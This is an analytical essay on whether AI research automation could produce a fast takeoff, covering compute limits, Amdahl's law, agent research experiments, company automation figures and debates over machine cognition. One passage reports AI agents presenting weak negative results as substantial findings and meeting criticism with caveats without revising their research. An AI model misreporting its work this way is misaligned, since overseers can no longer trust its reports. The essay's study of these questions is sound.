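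The evidence on how much a shortage of compute would slow AI research is mixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether labour can substitute for compute. In one of their models, it can. The other allows for the possibility that useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs. In that model, compute and labour are strong complements, so extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear which model is right. Small experiments can mislead researchers about what works at a large scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones, and they might get better at it.

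A shortage of compute could also limit the speed-up. The post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. If they arrived overnight, the stock of chips stayed fixed, and ideas got harder to find at about the rate in Chan and colleagues' calculation, the speed-up would fade instead of building on itself. Progress would start at 30 times today's rate but slow by half with every doubling of software quality. The first five doublings would take around seven months, compared with nearly two years at the current pace, and progress would then be back to about today's rate and still slowing.

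But the same formula would also imply that a company with the same chips and a single slow researcher could never become more than 30 times faster, no matter how much talent it added. That limit seems far too low. The ceiling depends on how short of researchers a company is to begin with, and nobody has measured that well.

Past progress may also have depended on training runs getting larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses evidence that the most important improvements in pretraining help much more in large runs than in small ones. The transformer, for example, was about 6 times as efficient as the older type of network it replaced in very small runs, and 28 times as efficient in runs 100 times larger. From 2017 to 2025, better algorithms appear to have made pretraining about 21,400 times more efficient. If training runs had stayed fairly small,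 the gain would have been only about 155-fold, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months rather than every 7.

Replacing 4.5 months with 13 in Chan and colleagues' calculation, and changing nothing else, would delay the tenfold speed-up from 17 months to about four years. But Forethought points out that the evidence could also support the opposite conclusion. If larger computers make new kinds of improvement possible, an explosion that began with much more compute than we have now might bring many ideas within reach. It's also uncertain whether reinforcement learning depends on scale in the same way, although Forethought thinks it probably does.

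Ho and Whitfill want experiments to settle some of this, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much each group discovers. Such experiments seem more useful than another estimate from the same historical data.

### Generation time

Even with enough chips, improvements take time. Ord's equation treats progress as smooth, but AI systems improve in steps. Researchers design a change, train or adjust a system, and use the result to design the next change. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time, and shows that a fixed generation time rules out infinite growth.

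If the exponent is still 1.5 but the system improves only once per unit of time, it starts at 1 and rises to 2, 4.8, 15, 76 and 740. At time 2, when the smooth version reaches infinity, this one is only at 4.8. Growth is still faster than exponential, and a steeper equation would make the steps much bigger. But only a finite number of steps fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is always finite.

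To reach infinity in a finite time, the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a case in which AI speeds up computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the steps instead take 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, so speed never becomes infinite. When the steps shrink fast enough, each improvement can be modest, as long as the improvements add up without limit.

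Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign the tools around a model in seconds, but that is a tiny part of what makes AI better at research, and the gains would soon run out. Better pretraining takes months, and a new method of making chips can take decades. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. In their calculation, the third doubling after automation takes less time than that, and the ninth takes about two weeks. To keep up that pace, companies would have to make training much shorter, get several doublings out of each run, or keep improving a model they had already trained. Chan and colleagues think the last might work, but they say there is no direct evidence on how far it can go.

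In Ord's own picture, progress starts out exponential at human speed, accelerates as AI shortens the loop, and settles into a much faster exponential when the loop can't get any shorter. Eventually it levels off as AI reaches some limit, which might be well short of perfect intelligence.

All of this is compatible with a fast takeoff. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster, without explosive growth, we would still get a decade of progress every year. Governments might therefore not have time to react even if AI can't improve infinitely fast.

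### The view that cognition would not be enough

Some critics think that even a machine with general cognition wouldn't bring a fast takeoff. The AI researcher François Chollet argued this in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes a summary in which Chollet says that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture, and that our environment, not our brain, currently limits our intelligence. On this view, putting a better brain into the same environment would achieve little.

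Chollet also denied that general intelligence exists. He relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that an intelligence explosion is possible, answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He objected that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds without any patterns. In such a world, a coin that had landed heads a thousand times in a row would be as likely as ever to land tails. In ours, a simple rule that learns a coin's bias from its past throws does well with almost any coin, so it is more general than a rule that always predicts 73% heads. Humans are more general still, which is why they, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon. This answer seems right,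 and it resembles Guerzhoy's objection to the proof that human-like AI is intractable.

Chollet's point about the environment is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games or teachers, but Go is an unusually convenient environment for learning, more so than AI research. Researchers can test an idea without leaving the data centre, but each test uses compute and takes time. Chollet's argument is therefore strongest as an argument about compute and generation time, which researchers can at least try to measure.

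According to Mind Matters (2018), Chollet also pointed out that no single human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than its own. That is true, but Chan and colleagues' loop uses a workforce of millions, which is rather like the civilisation that Chollet credits with human achievements.

Chollet expected intelligence to increase linearly, as he thought science had, despite the feedback between better tools and better research. There are two problems with this. First, whether progress is linear often depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating, and exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Second, scientific discoveries have never directly produced more scientists. Better physics might help to feed and educate a few more physicists after some decades, but better AI software could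 make it possible to run more automated AI researchers the same day. The history of science is therefore good evidence for diminishing returns, but much weaker evidence about how research would progress if its results could do further research.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, offers a broader alternative. They expect AI to be transformative in the way electricity and the internet were, and to remain a tool people can control. They contrast this with the idea of AI as something like a separate species. According to a summary of the essay, they think that human power comes from using tools rather than raw intelligence, and that "superintelligence" stops making sense once one separates what a system can do from the power it has. They also think regulation and other limits on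 speed will hold back AI's effects.

Chan and colleagues concede part of this, saying that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, since somebody would still have to run experiments, build supply chains and comply with regulations. But takeoff, as defined here, is about what AI can do, not how quickly hospitals and factories adopt it. An AI company could have a system far beyond human level in its data centre while most of the economy carried on as before. The company would also already own the tools that an AI researcher needs, mainly chips and code.

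In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) consider explosive growth possible but say that expecting it to last is a strong assumption, because growth in finite systems usually slows long before it reaches infinity. They also say that AI might turn out to be a normal technology, but they add that today's abilities will probably become very cheap even if the best systems stop improving. If the cost of running a given AI workload falls fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion now will cost under $1,000 in ten years. If that job is a research project, companies could repeat it a million times for the original price, though how much they learned would depend on how quickly the returns diminished.

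## Whether improving AI requires general cognition

The feedback loop needs AI that can do AI research. If that research requires general cognition, the strong form of the sceptics' first premise is correct, because the loop can't start until somebody builds a machine with general cognition. But if a system could do enough of the research while still being very bad at other work, such as running a restaurant, the loop could start first and might produce general cognition later.

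### One ability or several

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes takes the first view. He thinks AI could become excellent at research only through an ability that extends to everything else. He disagrees with Yudkowsky, who put much more weight on self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought human brains and institutions were so inefficient that AI would become far better than people at AI research and then rapidly improve itself.

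Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate AI research early because the work is digital and easy to measure. These reasons count against Byrnes, because if they make the work suit AI, a system might learn this job without being able to learn every job.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. Recursive self-improvement requires only the narrow ones, so AI could keep getting better at making AI efficient while improving much less at everything else. They find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. But they acknowledge that the division is a simplification. Progress would probably extend to maths and to coding in general, where answers are easy to check, and might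 eventually extend to other capabilities.

A purely narrow loop wouldn't be a takeoff, because the AI it produced wouldn't be far beyond human level at most things. It would refute the strong form of the first premise only if it led to something broader. That could happen through spillover, or because narrow systems tested so many designs that one of them turned out to have general cognition. To rule this out, Byrnes needs to show that a great deal of help from narrow systems wouldn't lead to such a design much sooner, which is harder than showing that language models themselves lack general cognition.

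### When people keep part of the work

An AI company can also benefit from AI that does only part of the job. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 90 days' worth of the work 100 times faster. That part now takes 0.9 days and the rest still takes 10, so the project takes 10.9 days and the whole is about 9 times faster. In general,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster it does that share. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

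| Share of the work done 100 times faster | Days for a 100-day project | Overall speed-up | Speed-up if AI took no time at all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50.5 | about 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 10.9 | about 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | about 50 | 100 |

Automating half of the work only doubles its speed, but going from 90% to 99% automation increases the speed more than fivefold. A company could therefore automate most of its research and see only a modest gain, then a very large one when it automated most of the rest.

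The middle row counts against the strong form of the premise. At 9 times the speed, two years of research would produce as much progress as 18 years at the old pace. AI might then go from human level to far beyond it within a few years, even if people still did a tenth of the work, including whatever takes real thought.

But p is a share of the project's total time, and the most quoted figures measure something else. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. If writing code had been half of the work, AI would have been doing about 40% of the total, and doing that part 100 times faster would make the whole project only about 1.7 times faster. The part that AI doesn't speed up also includes time spent waiting for experiments to finish, even if nobody is thinking during it. According to The Next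 Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the company's bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code, and Anthropic described this as a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

The law assumes that the list of tasks is fixed and that no task can replace another. But researchers can change how they work. If coding takes almost no time, a team can test ten ideas instead of spending a week deciding which one is best, so quick testing replaces some of the judgement. This makes the law too pessimistic. On the other hand, AI can create work that wasn't on the list, such as reviewing much more code.

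Cunningham and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to the algorithms themselves. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to almost nothing, training would still need half as much computing power as before. They expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the part that AI can't improve limits it. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If software already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip, improving the software can at most double that performance.

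### New ideas and extra copies

Perhaps the part that people keep is precisely the part that needs general cognition. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a model of this. A task consists of E decisions. A fraction ν of them are novel, which means that the AI can't reliably predict what the person directing it would want. The person has to specify those decisions, check the output, correct errors and divide up the work, so human effort is

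H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c's are the costs per decision of checking, correcting and dividing up.

In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of the decisions are novel. For a task of 1,000 decisions, a person spends 840 units of effort: 300 on specifying the novel decisions, 50 on checking and 490 on correcting errors. A much better agent, which catches most of its own errors, cuts the checking to 20 units and the correcting to about 39. But the person still spends 300 units on the novel decisions, so the total is about 360, and a task twice as long takes twice as much effort.

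Liang acknowledges that the model assumes this proportionality and that the simulations don't prove it. The model implies that human effort either grows in proportion to the task or stops growing because the AI can do all of it, with no intermediate case. Liang calls this the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong.

AI can take over routine work such as running experiments and tuning settings, and many copies can do it in parallel. But Liang thinks new architectures and theories come in a chain, in which each breakthrough depends on understanding the one before, so extra copies don't help. On this view, if 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is insight, AI can speed up science by about ten times at most.

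Insights may well have to come in order, but many researchers can look for the next one at the same time. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, one researcher will need 1,000 attempts on average, while 1,000 copies trying independently have a 63% chance that at least one of them finds it on the first attempt. Liang cites the writer Dwarkesh Patel's argument that if this worked, AI companies would already have put thousands of researchers on their hardest problems. But thousands of good researchers are very expensive and hard to find, and copies of an AI may not be. Recognising the one good idea among the 999 bad ones is a more serious difficulty.

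Even if Liang is right about copies, takeoff could still be fast. Liang grants that an AI that thought 100 times faster than a person could have a year's worth of insights in a few days, and describes this as fast in human time but slow in the AI's own. This assumes that the AI can have insights at all, which sceptics deny. The novelty bottleneck is therefore an argument against getting new ideas quickly by running more copies, and gives little reason to think that AI can't have new ideas.

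Liang thinks that continual learning would be the most likely way for the model to fail. If an agent learned so well during a task that the chance of needing a person fell to 1/2 at the second decision, 1/3 at the third and so on, 1,000 decisions would need a person only about 7.5 times, and 2,000 decisions only about 8.2 times. Liang knew of no system that could do this. (Claude Opus 4.6 helped to write the paper, including the mathematics, the simulation code and the drafts, while Liang supplied the hypothesis and directed the work. Liang says that this fits the model too.)

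### What agents can do on their own

The best-known measure of how much AI can do without help is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. METR measured task length by hiring programmers and timing them, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. One task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took people about eight hours. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds, and GPT-5 about three hours.

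METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes is at the upper end of what METR can measure without new tasks. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR can tell that its horizon is long but has too few failures to estimate it precisely. The measure is therefore least precise for the models with the longest horizons, which matter most to this argument.

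Even a precise figure would not measure research ability. A horizon of 16 hours refers to how long the task takes a human, not how long the model works alone. The tasks also need a way to be scored, so someone has already decided what counts as success. Anthropic distinguishes engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research, which includes deciding what to work on. Time horizons are much better evidence about engineering than about research.

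Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether an AI agent could take a research question through to a finished paper. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had to write a paper good enough for a top conference, with six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web. It couldn't look up the answer because the original findings weren't yet public. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's work as reviewers.

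The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, and one paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They also finished early, with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

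The researchers had told the agents to get reviews from other AI systems, and over dozens of rounds of revision, the reviews they got never recommended acceptance. The reviews included many of the criticisms the researchers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of changing the research.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and found nearly all the same failures. This is good evidence that the failures weren't specific to one model or set of tools. But two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two team members, Kapoor and Narayanan, wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, so they weren't neutral about the result either. However, the team has released the reviews and most of its materials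 for others to judge.

AI had seemed to do better in earlier tests that used ordinary peer review. In one test, a system wrote three papers for a 2025 workshop, and one of them scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues think such results mean little, because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes, and because reviewing is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

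Developers have released stronger models since these experiments, so the failures may not last. But Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

### Having ideas and judging them

Many AI researchers had expected this pattern. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Fifteen distinguished between generating research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected generating them to be harder for AI. A PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical of their data. Two others thought producing ideas would be easy but telling good ones from bad would be hard.

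The experiments by Kirgis and colleagues fit that last view better. The agents had reasonable ideas and criticized their own work fairly, but they didn't abandon bad approaches in response. This is a serious weakness, but it isn't obvious that fixing it would take a new kind of mind. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that, in some situations, AI is already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. A company might get quite far by having one system propose projects, another judge them, and a person step in only when a project needs to start again.

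Only two of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed clearly dismissed the possibility that AI could recursively improve itself, though 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Most of those at the leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. To explain the disagreement, people at the companies said that they had watched confident predictions of failure turn out false, and sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. People who believe in the project are also more likely to join the companies.

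The sample is small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and found 10 of the 25 participants through personal connections and recommendations. The interviews are also a year old. Some participants described systems that could handle tasks of one or two hours, and one guessed that reaching 40 hours would take five more doublings. By the following spring, METR's measurements implied that at least three of those doublings had happened.

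### Reports from inside the companies

AI companies have better evidence than any outsider, but they also choose what to publish. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, meaning that Claude did the work with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues put the share at 1% in March, and other accounts put it under 1% in February. These figures are compatible, and the rise is steep from either one.

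Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which is a good reason for caution. The index also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. If the rise continued at the same rate for another year, the effect would be very large, but the last tasks may be much harder to hand over than the first.

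OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) on 6 September, alongside the announcement that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. But people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

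OpenAI also measured 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still decide what needs doing and assign limited pieces of it, much as in Byrnes's analogy about angels. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nevertheless takes the trend seriously. He called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily around the time OpenAI published its figures (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

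Estimates of how much AI helps each researcher vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's figure of about 4 times for Claude Mythos Preview. People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 randomised trial that Liang describes, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then. METR tried to repeat the experiment in 2026 and found the results unreliable because developers refused to work without AI, which at least suggests they now find it valuable.

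Anthropic observed a fourfold productivity gain, but estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would take a gain about ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of that estimate, and guesses that making researchers' labour about 5 times faster would be enough. Its title also suggests some doubt about the fourfold figure.

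Under Amdahl's formula, a modest disagreement about how much AI research time is spent waiting for computers can lead to a very large disagreement about how good the AI has to be. If researchers' labour accounts for 62.5% of the time that progress takes, making that labour 5 times faster doubles the pace. If it accounts for about 51%, doubling the pace requires making it 40 times faster, and below 50% no speedup of labour is enough.

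### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether the loop is already strong enough to run on its own. By "self-sustaining acceleration" they mean that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the company added no more people or chips. In their model this requires

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

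The first factor is r, the returns to research effort. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. They take the third factor to be about 6.5, from studies of how capability rises with computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The second factor must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

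They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. The product is then about 0.6, so the loop speeds up progress but would fade without more people and chips. They think the 9% has been rising lately and don't rule out reaching the threshold soon. Chan and colleagues cite this work and conclude that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

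The calculation is useful for identifying what to measure, but its answer depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold, for all of the methods used to build a model. If the true figure is tenfold and nothing else changes, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the loop has already passed it. But research effort may be growing much faster than they assume. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing fivefold a year while algorithms improve threefold, the threshold rises to about 23%.

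AI could also progress very quickly below the threshold, because companies are adding people and chips every year. Companies would need to know how much of their research spending goes on staff, on experiments and on running AI researchers to tell which side of the threshold they are on. Cunningham and colleagues could find no public data on the last of these.

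## What counts as cognition, and what is found inside the models

The AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for a research project, but kept going with ideas that weren't working. Two observers could agree about everything the agents did and still disagree about whether they were thinking badly or not thinking at all. They could therefore also disagree about the sceptics' second premise, that no AI has general cognition, because they have different standards for what counts as cognition. Some people judge a system by how many things it does well. Others care about how efficiently it learns, whether it acts in a world that matters to it, or how it works inside.

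### Breadth of performance

Current systems have a strong claim to general intelligence if it is judged by breadth. In a comment in *Nature* in early 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued that if individual people have general intelligence, the best language models do too. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they look for competence in many domains, including maths, language, science and practical reasoning, with real depth in each. They don't require perfection or mastery of every field, because no person has either.

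Chen and his colleagues divide the evidence into three levels. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The expert level includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several subjects. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. The researchers think the best models have reached the expert level, and that we shouldn't demand more of a machine than of a person. They point out that we credit other people with intelligence without looking inside their heads.

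*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a Daily Nous discussion of the comment by philosophers, includes several of the team's answers to objections. Chen's team says that people, like models, get things wrong and assert them confidently, because they misremember. The team doesn't think models need bodies to be intelligent, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't make him less intelligent. Critics say that models lack a world model, but the team thinks that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. The team also doesn't think that intelligence requires forming independent goals or starting work unprompted, which models don't do. Its example is the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as something that gave accurate answers whenever people asked but did neither of those things.

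One reader noticed that the team's answer about bodies conflicts with its definition of general intelligence. The team uses a common definition, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but calls people biased if they expect a machine to do the tasks that involve controlling a body.

The answer about the Oracle matters more for takeoff. General cognition also includes acting over long periods without help, which an oracle doesn't do. Chen and his colleagues could therefore be right that models have general intelligence even if sceptics are right that no AI has general cognition. But an oracle that could answer any question about AI research would be extremely useful to a company with staff to ask the questions, and it might start an intelligence explosion even without general cognition.

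The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. He imagines a gigantic look-up table that stores a reply to anything anyone could type. It could pass any written test, but only the people who filled it in would be intelligent. Maudlin thinks we rightly attribute intelligence to other people partly because we know they have brains like ours. He considers the same behaviour weaker evidence of intelligence in a computer, because a computer has a very different origin.

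Maudlin is right that behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, but nobody could build a table of replies to every possible conversation. If there are 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10^470 possible conversations of only 100 tokens, and the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. A system that fits in a data centre and copes with conversations it has never seen must do more than look up replies. Maudlin says the size doesn't matter, because the table only has to show that an unintelligent system could behave well. He adds that language models prove such a system needn't be so big, but that assumes language models are unintelligent, which Chen's team disputes. The table's lack of intelligence also shouldn't reassure anyone worried about takeoff, because any designs for better AI it contained would still work.

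Vannacci (2026) argues in a published reply, *AI and the human mind*, that the known mechanism that generates a language model's text is enough to explain what the model does. He would accept that a system had AGI only if this mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour. It's hard to see how any machine could meet that standard, since some mechanism accounts for everything a machine does. If neuroscientists could explain every word a person says by the firing of neurons, we wouldn't conclude that the person had never had a thought. Engineers also understand too little of what their networks have learned for Vannacci's argument to work.

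Marcus replies in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that strong benchmark results, even on many tasks, aren't enough, because general intelligence should also be flexible and reliable. He cites an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms get a meaningful return from AI. The economic evidence seems weak, because a company can also fail to make money from brilliant employees. The point about reliability is stronger, especially for a system that has to work for weeks unsupervised. The preprint *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* makes a similar case, but grants that models have correctly solved some open problems in mathematics. Much of this dispute is therefore about whether good performance is evidence of general intelligence, rather than about how well models perform.

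### Efficiency in learning

François Chollet, whose argument against an intelligence explosion came up earlier, distinguishes intelligence from skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, given what was built in, how much experience it needed, and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. Suppose two chess programs start with no knowledge of the game and reach the same rating, one after 1,000 games and the other after 10 million. They are equally skilled, but by his definition the first is far more intelligent.

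Language models do badly by this standard because they need vastly more text than any child hears. Chen and his colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays as well as one who took a year. That's true, but it only shows that the two are equally good at chess, which Chollet would accept.

The standard is harder to apply to a model that has finished training. Such a model can often learn an invented word or notation from a few examples in its prompt. If pretraining is like a person's schooling, this learning counts for little, because the model has already had an enormous amount of experience. If pretraining is more like evolution, which prepared the human brain for learning, it counts for more. Either way, the model loses what it learned when the conversation ends, unless it has saved notes.

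For takeoff, learning efficiency matters most where experience is slow or costly to get. A learner that needs 10,000 attempts can master chess in an afternoon. If each attempt is a day-long experiment and they must be run one after another, the same learner will need 27 years, while one that needs 30 attempts will finish in a month. AI research includes both quick tests of code and very expensive training runs, so an inefficient learner could do well at part of it.

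Not everyone accepts this definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, treats learning efficiency as one sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition based on performance may be so loose that existing systems trivially meet it, while one based on learning efficiency may be so narrow that it measures aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle.

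### A world that matters

Hubert Dreyfus had a deeper objection to AI than the first-step fallacy. He thought people can tell what is relevant because they have bodies, needs and projects. A thirsty person notices the glass of water on a table and ignores the grain of the wood. A program has to work out which of countless facts bear on the situation, and nothing in the situation matters to it. Richard Meadows's argument about living things belongs to the same tradition, and Sarah Constantin's doubts about goals are close to it. *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), from a robotics group at Brown University, likewise argues that something profound is missing from language models, even though they can write a sonnet on demand.

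Language models fail this standard almost by definition, because they have no bodies and nothing at stake. A Daily Nous reader thought it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly, and complained that Chen's team had dismissed the idea in a few sentences. The complaint seems fair. But an AI that does research may not need goals of its own, because a company can supply them.

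A company would find it much harder to supply a sense of what is relevant at every step. Kirgis and colleagues' agents already had sensible criticisms, and a person who cared about the result would probably have seen that some were fatal. This looks a lot like the problem Dreyfus described, but better training might solve it without giving the agents bodies.

### Meaning and inner models

Other critics think the trouble is in how language models work. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and communicative intent (quoted in hugcis' notes on the paper, also titled *Climbing towards NLU*). Text contains the words people used, but not what they were trying to do with them.

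Bender and Koller imagine a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people sending messages. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks the person at the other end, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't give a useful answer.

Current language models would give decent advice about the bear, because they have read a lot about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller can reply that the models are repeating other people's advice, but their argument is explicitly about systems that learn only by predicting strings. Developers now also train models on images and reward them when their programs run correctly, so the models' words have some connection to things outside the text. If an image file is just more form, it's hard to explain why the signals in a person's optic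 nerve aren't.

The philosopher John Searle made a related argument with his Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. The person might give perfect replies without understanding any of them. If Searle is right, no amount of good performance can prove understanding. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. Searle and the functionalists argued about this for decades, and new AI systems are unlikely to settle it.

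Researchers can make progress on a more modest version of the disagreement, which is whether a network that predicts something well contains a model of whatever produces the data or only a lot of shortcuts. They can look inside the network for signs of which it has.

### Game boards and planets

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal moves in Othello, a game in which two players place and flip discs on an eight-by-eight board. They gave the network lists of moves, but never the rules or a picture of the board. They trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to read the position of the discs from the first network's internal activity, and it mostly succeeded. When they changed that activity to represent a different board, the first network's predictions changed to suit that board.

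This is strong evidence against the view that predicting sequences can never produce an internal model of what underlies them. But an Othello board is small, and the list of moves completely determines its state. The researchers also knew what they were looking for. A probe may find the board state in the network's activity even if the network mostly relies on something else.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested what a network relies on when it learns something new. They simulated planets moving around ten million suns and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would go next. The network predicted almost perfectly, even for solar systems it hadn't seen.

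Newton explained such orbits with a law of gravity, under which the force between a planet and its sun is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues gave the network some extra training to predict this force. If it already used something like Newton's law to predict orbits, this should have been easy.

Its predictions were poor. The team then used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's predictions for each of five different samples of solar systems. The program found five different laws, all of them nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so it did not depend on the distance from the sun. When the team gave a learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

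The team also trained networks to play Othello. The networks' top choices were legal about 90% of the time, but when they had to learn new facts about the board, they tended to confuse positions that allowed the same next moves. Two boards can differ in several discs and still allow the same moves, so training a network only to predict legal moves does little to make it distinguish them. On a measure of how well networks distinguish different boards, where 1 is perfect, an untrained transformer scored 0.84 and one trained on Othello scored 0.62. Other researchers have described the internal workings of an Othello network as a "bag of heuristics", or a collection of separate rules of thumb.

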